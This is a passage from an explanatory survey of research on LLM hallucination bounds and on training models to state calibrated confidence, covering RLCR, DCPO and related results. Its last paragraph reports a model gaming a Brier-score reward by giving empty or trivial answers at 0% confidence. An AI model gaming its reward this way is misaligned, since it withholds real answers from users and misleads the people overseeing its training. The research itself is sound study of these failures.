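1. Each error that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
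2. The valid responses that the model rejects make up half of the share of source text that lies below the threshold. Doubling them gives that whole share.
3. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is the same to within δ.
4. Valid responses can fill at most |V| / |E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

### The birthday example

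Suppose again that 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are one-offs, so that about 20% of new questions concern people whose birthdays aren't in the data. Suppose also that the source text always gives a date. Each question has 364 wrong dates, and a calibrated base model gives each date a probability of 1/365 when it doesn't know the answer. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all 365 dates, including the right one. These rejected right dates are 20% of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. There are two valid responses to each question, the right date and "I don't know", and δ is zero. The bound is therefore

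2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.195

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

Kalai and colleagues summarize this as hallucinating on at least 20% of birthday facts, but the guarantee is weaker because the one-off rate is only an estimate. Their full theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N) / √N, where N is the number of training examples. This lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate to about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million.

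Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that nearly meets the bound. When a question is missing from its training data, the model says "I don't know" at the rate found in the source text and otherwise guesses at random, even though it lacks the answer.

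The training data mention nearly all country capitals many times, so their one-off rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't require a calibrated model to make errors about them, and models do rarely get capitals wrong. But a low one-off rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. The titles of books and articles also tend to appear in several places, such as catalogues and authors' web pages, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

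### A weak requirement

δ is a weaker measure of calibration than ECE because it checks only one threshold. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero, although it had learned nothing.

This weakness makes the theorem apply more widely. The bound requires only a small δ, not calibration at every probability, and ordinary base training tends to produce a small δ. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by the same factor and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the logarithmic penalty changes as that factor moves away from 1. Training a sufficiently flexible model should therefore keep δ small, for the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues gave for base models' calibration over meanings.

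### Should a truthful model be poorly calibrated?

Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". This follows from the bound, because if err is zero and the model can't recognize valid answers to some questions, δ has to be large. The remark applies only to calibration in the sense of matching the source text.

Three imaginary models show the difference. All three correctly answer questions about the birthdays in their training data and state 100% confidence in those answers. They differ on the other 20% of questions.

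| Model | Response when the birthday is unknown | False answers | δ | ECE of confidence in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A random date, with 0.3% confidence | 19.9% | 0 | 0 |
| E | "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |
| F | Always January 1, with 100% confidence | 19.9% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Model E never states a falsehood. Its δ is 0.20 because it answers "I don't know" to 20% of the questions, while the source text always gives a date. This fails to imitate the source but does no harm to a user who wants true answers. Every date it gives with 100% confidence is right, so its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. If a user insisted on a guess, it could give one with 0.3% confidence and remain calibrated.

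Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* article. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

This way of avoiding falsehoods has two drawbacks. Model E is less useful than a model that can give more birthdays correctly, and it has to detect which birthdays it can't give correctly. In practice, that requires confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration in the everyday sense, together with a high AUROC, can therefore help a model give up calibration in the theorem's sense.

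Kalai and colleagues distinguish hallucination from errors in stated confidence, because a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, hallucinates every time but has no calibration error.

The theorem therefore doesn't justify the loss of calibration that OpenAI found in GPT-4 after post-training. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's graphs and say they fit the theory, because post-training reduced hallucination and increased calibration error. They also note that the graphs measure calibration on a multiple-choice test, which is a different kind of calibration from the one they study. The test has no "I don't know" option, so abstaining can't explain GPT-4's higher calibration error there.

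The *Nature* article also has a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no way to abstain. If C is the number of options,

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve in the validity test. The formula has no δ, so miscalibration doesn't lower the bound on errors. For example, a trigram model can't tell whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the deciding pronoun came earlier in the sentence. If both cases are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however well calibrated it is.

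### Does giving up calibration help?

Model F shows that miscalibration alone doesn't prevent falsehoods. Its δ is about as large as Model E's, so the bound doesn't require it to make any errors, but it still gets 19.9% of the questions wrong.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a general version of this point in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They call the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data its innovation rate. If K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen ones, then on average

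hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / |U|)

When true statements are rare, almost everything new that a model writes is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements puts most of it on falsehoods, and one that concentrates it on a single statement usually picks the wrong one. A model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never going beyond its training data, as Model E does when it declines to name a date. So where many facts are missing, a model has to be miscalibrated to avoid falsehoods, but only some kinds of miscalibration avoid them.

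This conclusion depends heavily on how the framework defines truth. As Das and Srivastava explain, a statement counts as a fact only if the source of the training data could produce it. If the source is Wikipedia, anything a model writes that isn't in Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The framework also assumes that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more plausible than another. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where known compounds give clues about undiscovered ones. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts that are even mildly systematic.

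### Tests with controlled training data

Outsiders can't count the one-off facts in most commercial models' training data, so researchers have tested the theory on models whose data they control. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the one-off rate rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is one reason hallucination could stay below the one-off rate without contradicting the theorem.

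They then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 models on invented biographies, with one-off rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer hallucinations. To test the role of calibration, they made some models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. In one T5-Small run with a one-off rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed at about its level before the repetition began, while ordinary training continued to improve accuracy but left hallucination high.

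This is evidence of a trade-off between hallucination and accuracy, but the effect depended on the model and the timing. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models and increased it in both GPT-2 models. Early repetition reduced it by 8–10% in the GPT-2 models and had little or no effect on the T5 models. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the models. So, as Das and Srivastava's result suggests, extra miscalibration doesn't reliably make a model more truthful. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making a model more likely to write facts it has learned well, which would also reduce its innovation rate.

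In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in areas where new statements can be true. They argue that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave a model almost no chance of making a discovery, because true statements outside the training data are no easier to pick out than false ones. Their alternative adds a "frontier" of plausible unseen statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The expected number of discoveries per hallucination on this frontier lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model should produce one hallucination for each discovery.

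They fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose materials with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They varied the one-off rate from 0 to 1 and counted a discovery when a model exactly reproduced a held-out answer. Discoveries rose with the one-off rate on both tasks. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database snapshot as its training data, hallucinations also rose with the rate. This supports the idea that both come from a tendency to go beyond the training data, although "one-off" was defined more loosely here. In the materials task, it meant a combination of chemical elements that appeared once, rather than a single fact.

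Calibration also affected whether a higher one-off rate led to more discoveries. With one pass through the materials data in the second stage of training, gpt-oss-20b's ECE stayed nearly the same at every one-off rate. With three or five passes, ECE increased with the one-off rate, and a higher one-off rate no longer brought more discoveries. The extra passes increased discoveries when the one-off rate was low, but at high rates a single pass produced the most.

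## Can one reward improve both accuracy and calibration?

In theory, a single reward can favor both accurate answers and honest confidence. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues proposed, does this by subtracting a Brier penalty from the RLVR reward. In their experiments, it made models much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Researchers who reran it on other problems, especially hard mathematics, found larger drops in accuracy.

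### The reward and the theorem

The model writes an answer and its confidence, q. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the RLCR reward is

z − (q − z)²

A right answer given with confidence q therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². At 90% confidence these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81, and at 10% confidence they are 0.19 and −0.01.

Damani and colleagues prove two things about this reward:

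- For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right.
- Among answers given with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Both results follow from the formula for the expected Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

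When q = p, the last term is zero and the expected reward is p², which grows with p. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so an honest attempt with any chance of success earns more on average.

The theorem extends to other proper scoring rules if, at every stated confidence q, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the bonus for a right answer. With the Brier score the difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is never more than RLCR's bonus of 1. With the logarithmic score the difference has no upper limit, so a reward based on it can favor deliberately wrong answers. (The last line of the printed proof omits the bonus and reverses two signs, but the condition it states is correct.) Tan and colleagues study a wider family of rewards, in which the bonus can depend on the stated confidence.

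So a model that always found the highest-reward response would be as accurate under RLCR as under RLVR, and under RLCR it would also be calibrated. The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a model, or how strongly the reward pushes toward one during training.

### Results against RLVR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 32 responses to each question. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the step that Bereket and Leskovec found can make forecasts overconfident. They also used an additional reward to train the model to write its reasoning, answer, uncertainty analysis and confidence in separate marked parts.

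One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, the researchers removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The other set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: RLCR | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR | AUROC: RLVR | AUROC: RLCR |
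|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar tasks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics tests | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five unfamiliar tasks | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Calibration improved in every row, and because accuracy hardly changed, higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. AUROC rose too, so the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But most of the gain on HotpotQA came from lower confidence overall. The Brier score there fell from 0.37 to 0.21, and a model that gave 62% confidence to every answer would have scored about 0.24.

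The calibration reward mattered more than the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on unfamiliar tasks. Skipping it also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to the RLVR model's 92.

Better-calibrated confidence can also raise accuracy. When the researchers sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence in it, the RLCR model got more questions right than with a plain majority vote. But its confidence was far from reliable on unfamiliar tasks, where its stated confidences in conflicting answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

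Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR had an accuracy of 61.3% and an ECE of 0.09, compared with 61.7% and 0.38 for RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR had an accuracy of 61.8% and an ECE of 0.23, compared with 62.7% and 0.36 for RLVR. In all four comparisons, RLCR was slightly less accurate than RLVR on the task it was trained for. Each gap is under one percentage point and could be chance on a test of 1,000 questions, but since all four are in the same direction, RLCR may slightly reduce accuracy.

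### The variant that lost accuracy

The model's analyses of its uncertainty in mathematics were generic and rarely referred to specific steps. To improve them, Damani and colleagues added a short SFT stage before RLCR, using 500 solutions from the base model and uncertainty analyses of them written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. This variant had the best calibration of the mathematics-trained models, with an ECE of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks. But its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

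Damani and colleagues first suggested that SFT had made the model forget some of its abilities. They then read its responses and found that it often worked out the right answer but gave an unrelated number as its final answer. After they added a prompt instruction not to give arbitrary numbers as final answers to non-mathematical questions, accuracy rose to 49.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the SFT stage, and ECE rose slightly to 0.21. Most of the accuracy loss therefore came from a formatting habit learned in mathematics training rather than from better calibration.

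### Reruns by other researchers

Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, to compare it with their GRPO model. They tested the GRPO model with and without asking it to state its confidence. The table gives accuracy on each of their five mathematics tests. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is harder.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO, asked for confidence | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
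| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

RLCR averaged 56.5% accuracy, 0.9 points below GRPO when both stated their confidence (57.4%) and 3.9 points below GRPO when it was not asked to (60.4%). Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward. The GRPO model was trained without confidence prompts, so 57.4% may understate what it could do with practice. The 3.9-point gap shows the full drop from switching to RLCR, but part of that drop may come from having to write a confidence at all. Training a model with the confidence prompt and a reward for correctness alone would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of stating a confidence.

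The average also doesn't show that, when both models stated their confidence, RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on the three easier tests but less accurate on both AIME tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 7.2-point gap there is about two problems. RLCR also reduced the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139 and raised AUROC from 0.532 to 0.753.

GRPO also produced higher accuracy than RLCR in Ma and colleagues' other experiments. The model trained with GRPO solved 32.0% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 26.7% for the model trained with RLCR. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and both models were more accurate with GRPO on all five mathematics tests. Qwen3-14B averaged 64.3% with GRPO and 59.8% with RLCR, while Llama averaged 14.1% with GRPO and 10.6% with RLCR.

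In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RLCR on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. The model's accuracy on AIME peaked at around step 400 and then fell, while its Brier score generally kept improving. They concluded that RLCR can trade accuracy for calibration.

Part of that improvement in the Brier score may have come from the fall in accuracy. When accuracy, a, is below 50%, the score's uncertainty term, a(1 − a), shrinks as accuracy falls. A calibrated model that gave every answer the same confidence would improve its Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.13 if its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. The decline in accuracy is still a loss, and lack of training time can't explain it. The same base model generally kept improving on AIME when trained with Arora and colleagues' method for failing gracefully, although that method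 changes both the reward and the training algorithm.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, question how much RLCR improves calibration. They trained Qwen3-8B with it and found that ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model kept using a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

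Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's responses before training, fewer than 5% of which stated confidence below 50%. They prove that the push toward or away from a confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model uses it, so a value that appears in 1 of 1,000 responses gets very little reinforcement even if it would be the best choice. Their remedy is a supervised fine-tuning stage before RLCR that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence. Across 16 benchmarks and five training methods, this stage improved calibration and AUROC while accuracy stayed about the same.

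Wang and colleagues' AUROC result conflicts with that of Ma and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-8B on the DeepScaleR problems. Damani and colleagues' own run with Qwen3-8B falls in between, with a HotpotQA AUROC of 0.58 under RLCR and 0.53 under RLVR. All three reruns compared RLCR with the researchers' own methods, and the researchers may not have tuned RLCR as carefully as its developers did. ECE fell in every experiment that measured it, so that result is secure. The effects on accuracy and AUROC depend much more on the model, the problems and the training details.

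### Why hard questions may suffer

The formula for the expected reward suggests one reason RLCR might do worse on hard problems. A calibrated model with a chance p of being right has an expected reward of p under RLVR and p² under RLCR. The table shows how much this reward increases when the model becomes five percentage points more likely to be right. The last column applies only a third of the Brier penalty.

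| Chance of being right | Gain under RLVR | Gain under RLCR | Gain with one-third penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 10% | 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.036 |
| 45% → 50% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.049 |
| 85% → 90% | 0.05 | 0.0875 | 0.063 |

Under RLCR, raising accuracy on a question from 5% to 10% adds less than a sixth as much reward as it does under RLVR, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds almost twice as much. RLCR therefore gives the model little incentive to improve on questions it usually gets wrong, and a stronger one on questions it usually gets right.

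The effect should also grow during training. At confidence q, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one. If an overconfident model starts out giving 95% confidence on every question, the difference is 1.9, nearly twice the difference under RLVR. Once the model has learned to give 5% on hard questions, the difference on those questions is only 0.1, and at 0% confidence it is zero. Arora and colleagues found that one of their models used only three confidence values on its training problems, 0%, 10% and 20%, so the difference was never more than 0.4.

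This could explain why accuracy on AIME stopped rising partway through training. It doesn't explain why accuracy then fell, because the reward still slightly favors right answers. Updates from easier questions may have changed weights that the model also needed for harder ones, and the reward on the harder ones may have been too weak to restore them.

The weak incentive isn't an error in the reward. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, study a reward for models that may decline to answer. The user sets a threshold t, and a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one earns −t and declining earns 0. Suppose that a model answers whenever its confidence q is above the threshold. If we average its reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and double the result, we get

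- 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer;
- −q² for a wrong answer.

These rewards are the same as RLCR's. RLCR therefore rewards an answer as if it served many users with different confidence thresholds, and an answer with 10% confidence helps only those whose threshold is below 10%. This may be a fair way to value a finished model's answers, but it is less suitable as a training incentive, because a model usually has to improve from 5% to 10% accuracy before it can reach 90%.

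GRPO's scaling can remove the effect. If every response to a question states the same confidence, all right answers get one reward and all wrong answers get another. He et al. show that when a group contains only two rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference between them. If one response in eight is right, GRPO assigns it a value of 2.65 and each wrong one a value of −0.38, whether the stated confidence is 5% or 95%. The incentive is then the same as under RLVR. When the stated confidences differ within a group, the scaling doesn't cancel the effect exactly.

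This makes the p² explanation harder to apply to the experiments. Arora and colleagues used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weak incentive should have been present when their model's accuracy fell. Damani and colleagues also left out the division but found almost no loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues describe GRPO with the division and found clear losses, but they don't say whether their RLCR runs included the division. The explanation fits the pattern of losses on AIME, but no experiment has yet isolated the effect, for example by changing only the weight of the Brier penalty and comparing progress on easy and hard questions.

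### Changing the balance

Researchers have tried several ways to strengthen the incentive for correctness. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies models that use tools, points out that the lowest RLCR reward for a right answer equals the highest one for a wrong answer, since both are 0 at 0% confidence. The paper therefore tried multiplying the Brier penalty by one-third, so that a right answer always earns at least 0.67 and a wrong one never earns more than 0. As the table above shows, this restores most of the gain in reward from raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10%. Honest confidence still gives the best expected reward, but the penalty for exaggerating it is only a third as large.

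Another option is to give the calibration term less weight early in training, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does. Its method measures confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agree. If a hard question produces several different wrong answers and one right one, the right answer gets the same low confidence as the others. The calibration term then gives the right answer the lowest score in the group, because low confidence is appropriate for a wrong answer but not for a right one. This happens most often when accuracy is low, as it tends to be early in training.

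A third approach leaves the reward unchanged and gives more weight to answers whose results the model failed to predict. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the model predict whether each answer will succeed before the checker grades it. If the prediction is wrong, training doubles the size of the update from that answer.

By the end of training, 24% of the answers that the model expected to be right on science questions were wrong, compared with 34% under the same training without extra weight on surprising answers. Average accuracy was 64.0% with the extra weight and 63.0% without it. Doubling the updates from randomly chosen answers instead raised accuracy to 65.4%, but 33% of the answers that the model expected to be right were still wrong. The method therefore seems to reduce overconfident mistakes, but its small gain in accuracy doesn't depend on choosing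 the surprising answers. The model made only yes-or-no predictions about whether it would be right, so these results don't show whether a stated confidence of 70% would be accurate.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation for the losses, which they call a fundamental gradient conflict. A gradient is the direction in which small changes to a model's weights raise some quantity fastest. If two gradients have a negative inner product, a small step along one lowers the other quantity. Ma and colleagues state that the gradients of accuracy and calibration have a negative inner product whenever a model is overconfident and is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

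Their argument considers the responses that a model could give to a single question. Let r be the share that are right and c their average confidence. R is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is the response's confidence. If we measure miscalibration by the squared gap (c − r)², their inner product is

−2(c − r) × Cov(R, φ)

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if correct responses tend to have higher confidence. When it is positive, the result is negative for an overconfident model, because c is larger than r. Training can lower average confidence by making high-confidence responses less likely, but those responses are correct more often.

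The derivation treats r as fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient, even though r is the model's own accuracy and changes with its weights. If we include that change, the inner product becomes

2(c − r) × [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

where Var is the variance. To find its sign, let d be the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Then Var(R) = r(1 − r) and Cov(R, φ) = r(1 − r)d, so the inner product equals

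2(c − r) × r(1 − r) × (1 − d)

The difference d is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the model gives 100% confidence to every right response and 0% to every wrong one. Such a model isn't overconfident, so for any overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the inner product is positive and the conflict disappears.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its average confidence is 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, or 89% overall. The original formula gives −0.024, and the corrected one gives +0.21. The sign changes because raising accuracy narrows the gap between the model's 89% confidence and its 40% accuracy. The same effect lowers ECE when accuracy rises, so the positive sign doesn't mean that the model's confidence becomes more informative.

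The original formula does apply if training compares confidence with a fixed target, such as the accuracy measured in an earlier batch of responses. Even then, with equal weight on accuracy and the squared gap, the calibration term slows the improvement in accuracy by only a fraction 2(c − r)d. This is about 10% in the example and never exceeds one half, because a large d leaves little room for overconfidence. The model can also avoid the conflict by stating lower confidence in the same answer, which improves calibration without changing accuracy. Both formulas assume that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which is only roughly true of a language model.

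RLCR works differently from either version, because it compares each response's confidence with that response's own result. If all the responses to a question state confidence q, the inner product of the accuracy gradient with the gradient of the Brier term is

r(1 − r) × (2q − 1)

This is positive when confidence is above 50% and negative when it is below, regardless of whether the model is overconfident. The two terms in RLCR's reward therefore conflict when the model states low confidence, not when it is most overconfident. The correctness reward adds r(1 − r), which brings the total to 2q × r(1 − r). So the Brier term can cancel much of the push toward right answers on hard questions, but it can't reverse it.

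## Does training answers and confidence separately avoid the trade-off?

Training answers and confidence separately avoids most of the accuracy loss that some researchers found with RLCR. Developers can correct only the confidence of a finished model, which can't lower accuracy but often works poorly on unfamiliar tasks. They can also train one model with separate rewards for its answers and its confidence.

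### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues applied to image-recognition networks in 2017. It raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The temperature, T, is the same for every question.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%. With T = 2, we take the square roots, which are 0.949, 0.245, 0.173 and 0.100, and divide each by their sum, 1.467. The new probabilities are 64.7%, 16.7%, 11.8% and 6.8%. The options stay in the same order, so the model still gives the same answer and its accuracy can't change. Developers choose T by trying different values on questions with known answers.

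Xiao and colleagues tried this on their four overconfident models. On new questions from the three multiple-choice sets used to choose T, it cut ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.060–0.113. Results varied more on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, where ECE fell from 0.085 to 0.022 for Vicuna-7B but only from 0.133 to 0.116 for Olmo 2 7B.

A single temperature can't correct different amounts of overconfidence on different questions. If the model in the example gives the same probabilities on easy and hard questions, but gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, T = 2 lowers its confidence to 65% on both. If the two kinds are equally common, that is close to its overall accuracy of 70% but far from its accuracy on either kind.

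Developers can correct stated confidence in a similar way, by replacing each stated number with the model's accuracy on the answers where it gave that number. But this can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones given with the same confidence. After RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B claimed near-certainty on almost every HotpotQA question, so the best correction would be a constant 63%, which would leave its AUROC at 0.50.

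### A second model that judges the answers

A separate classifier can supply the confidence estimate. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read a question and the RLVR model's solution and predict whether the answer was right. They trained one version with the logarithmic score and another with the Brier score. They also tried a linear probe, a much simpler formula that predicts correctness from the RLVR model's internal activations. None of these methods changes the RLVR model's answers, so its accuracy stays the same.

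| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Unfamiliar tasks: ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR model's own statement | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model, logarithmic score | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Second model, Brier score | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLCR model's own statement | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

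On HotpotQA, the second model did nearly as well as RLCR. On mathematics it had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67) and the same ECE (0.10). Its calibration was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. The version trained with the logarithmic score had an ECE of 0.64 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and 0.15 on TriviaQA, while the Brier version had 0.06 and 0.37. This is what we would expect if the logarithmic version gave about 76% confidence on both tests and the Brier version about 20%, even though the RLVR model got 12% right on SimpleQA and 62% on TriviaQA.

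The second model also roughly doubles the computation needed to answer, and it may not always be necessary. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than either classifier's. Adjusting those probabilities with an order-preserving formula would keep that AUROC and could remove most of their calibration error.

Ma and colleagues had much less success with a classifier. On AIME 2024, their GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.363 with the classifier, only slightly lower than the 0.370 it had with token probabilities. Averaged over their five mathematics tests, the classifier made the confidence worse, raising ECE from 0.248 to 0.271 and lowering AUROC from 0.749 to 0.575.

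They conclude that RLVR distorts a model's internal representations so much that later corrections are ineffective. The differences between the two classifiers offer a simpler explanation:

- Damani and colleagues' classifier was a pretrained language model that could read the solution and look for mistakes. Ma and colleagues' was a three-layer network that received only token log-probabilities.
- Damani and colleagues trained theirs on whether each answer was right. Ma and colleagues used the average accuracy of the sampled answers to each question, so right and wrong answers to the same question had the same target.

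The token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.749 after RLVR, so useful information survived the training, but the small classifier lost much of it. Damani and colleagues also found that classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better when the solution came with a written analysis of its uncertainties, while a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about as well without the analysis.

### Two rewards in one model

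Ma and colleagues' own method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), trains a single model to do both jobs. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then its confidence. It does this eight times for each question.
2. Each answer gets the ordinary RLVR reward.
3. Each confidence statement gets its own target, halfway between that answer's result and the average result of the eight answers.
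4. The reward for the confidence statement is minus the distance between the stated confidence and the target.
5. GRPO compares the two kinds of reward separately within the group. A mask then applies the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the tokens of the confidence statement.

If two of the eight answers are right, the group average is 0.25. The target confidence is 0.625 for each right answer and 0.125 for each wrong one. Across all eight answers, these targets average 0.25, which matches the share of right answers.

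The table shows averages over the five mathematics tests for Qwen3-8B, including versions of DCPO with one part changed.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, asked for confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, group average as the only target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, own result as the only target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
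| DCPO, rewards not separated | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO, off-policy calibration training | 56.3% | 0.223 |

DCPO was as accurate as GRPO and slightly better calibrated than RLCR. Its largest accuracy advantage over RLCR was on AIME 2024, where it got 41.6% right compared with 32.8%. Results were similar on programming problems, where DCPO averaged 51.5% accuracy and GRPO averaged 51.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, DCPO again matched GRPO's accuracy, and its ECE was only slightly lower than RLCR's. Its average ECE on Llama was about 0.31, which is still very poor.

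Like RLCR, DCPO trains the model to state its confidence after each answer, but it rewards the reasoning for correctness alone. DCPO's accuracy didn't fall, so RLCR's probably didn't fall just because the model had to state a confidence. DCPO also rewards a right answer equally at any stated confidence, whereas RLCR rewards it less when the confidence is lower. That difference could explain RLCR's losses without the gradient conflict that Ma and colleagues proposed.

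The separation isn't complete, however, because the mask controls which tokens each reward affects, but all the tokens come from the same weights. When each answer's own result was the only confidence target, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 58.7%, even though the reward for reasoning was the same. Either updates to the confidence tokens affected the reasoning through the shared weights, or the difference is chance, which is possible because two of the five tests have only 30 problems each.

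Damani and colleagues tested a similar separation in two stages. They further trained the RLVR model for HotpotQA with the Brier score alone. When they applied this reward to the whole response, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, a case of confidence reward hacking. When they applied it only to the uncertainty analysis and the stated confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08.

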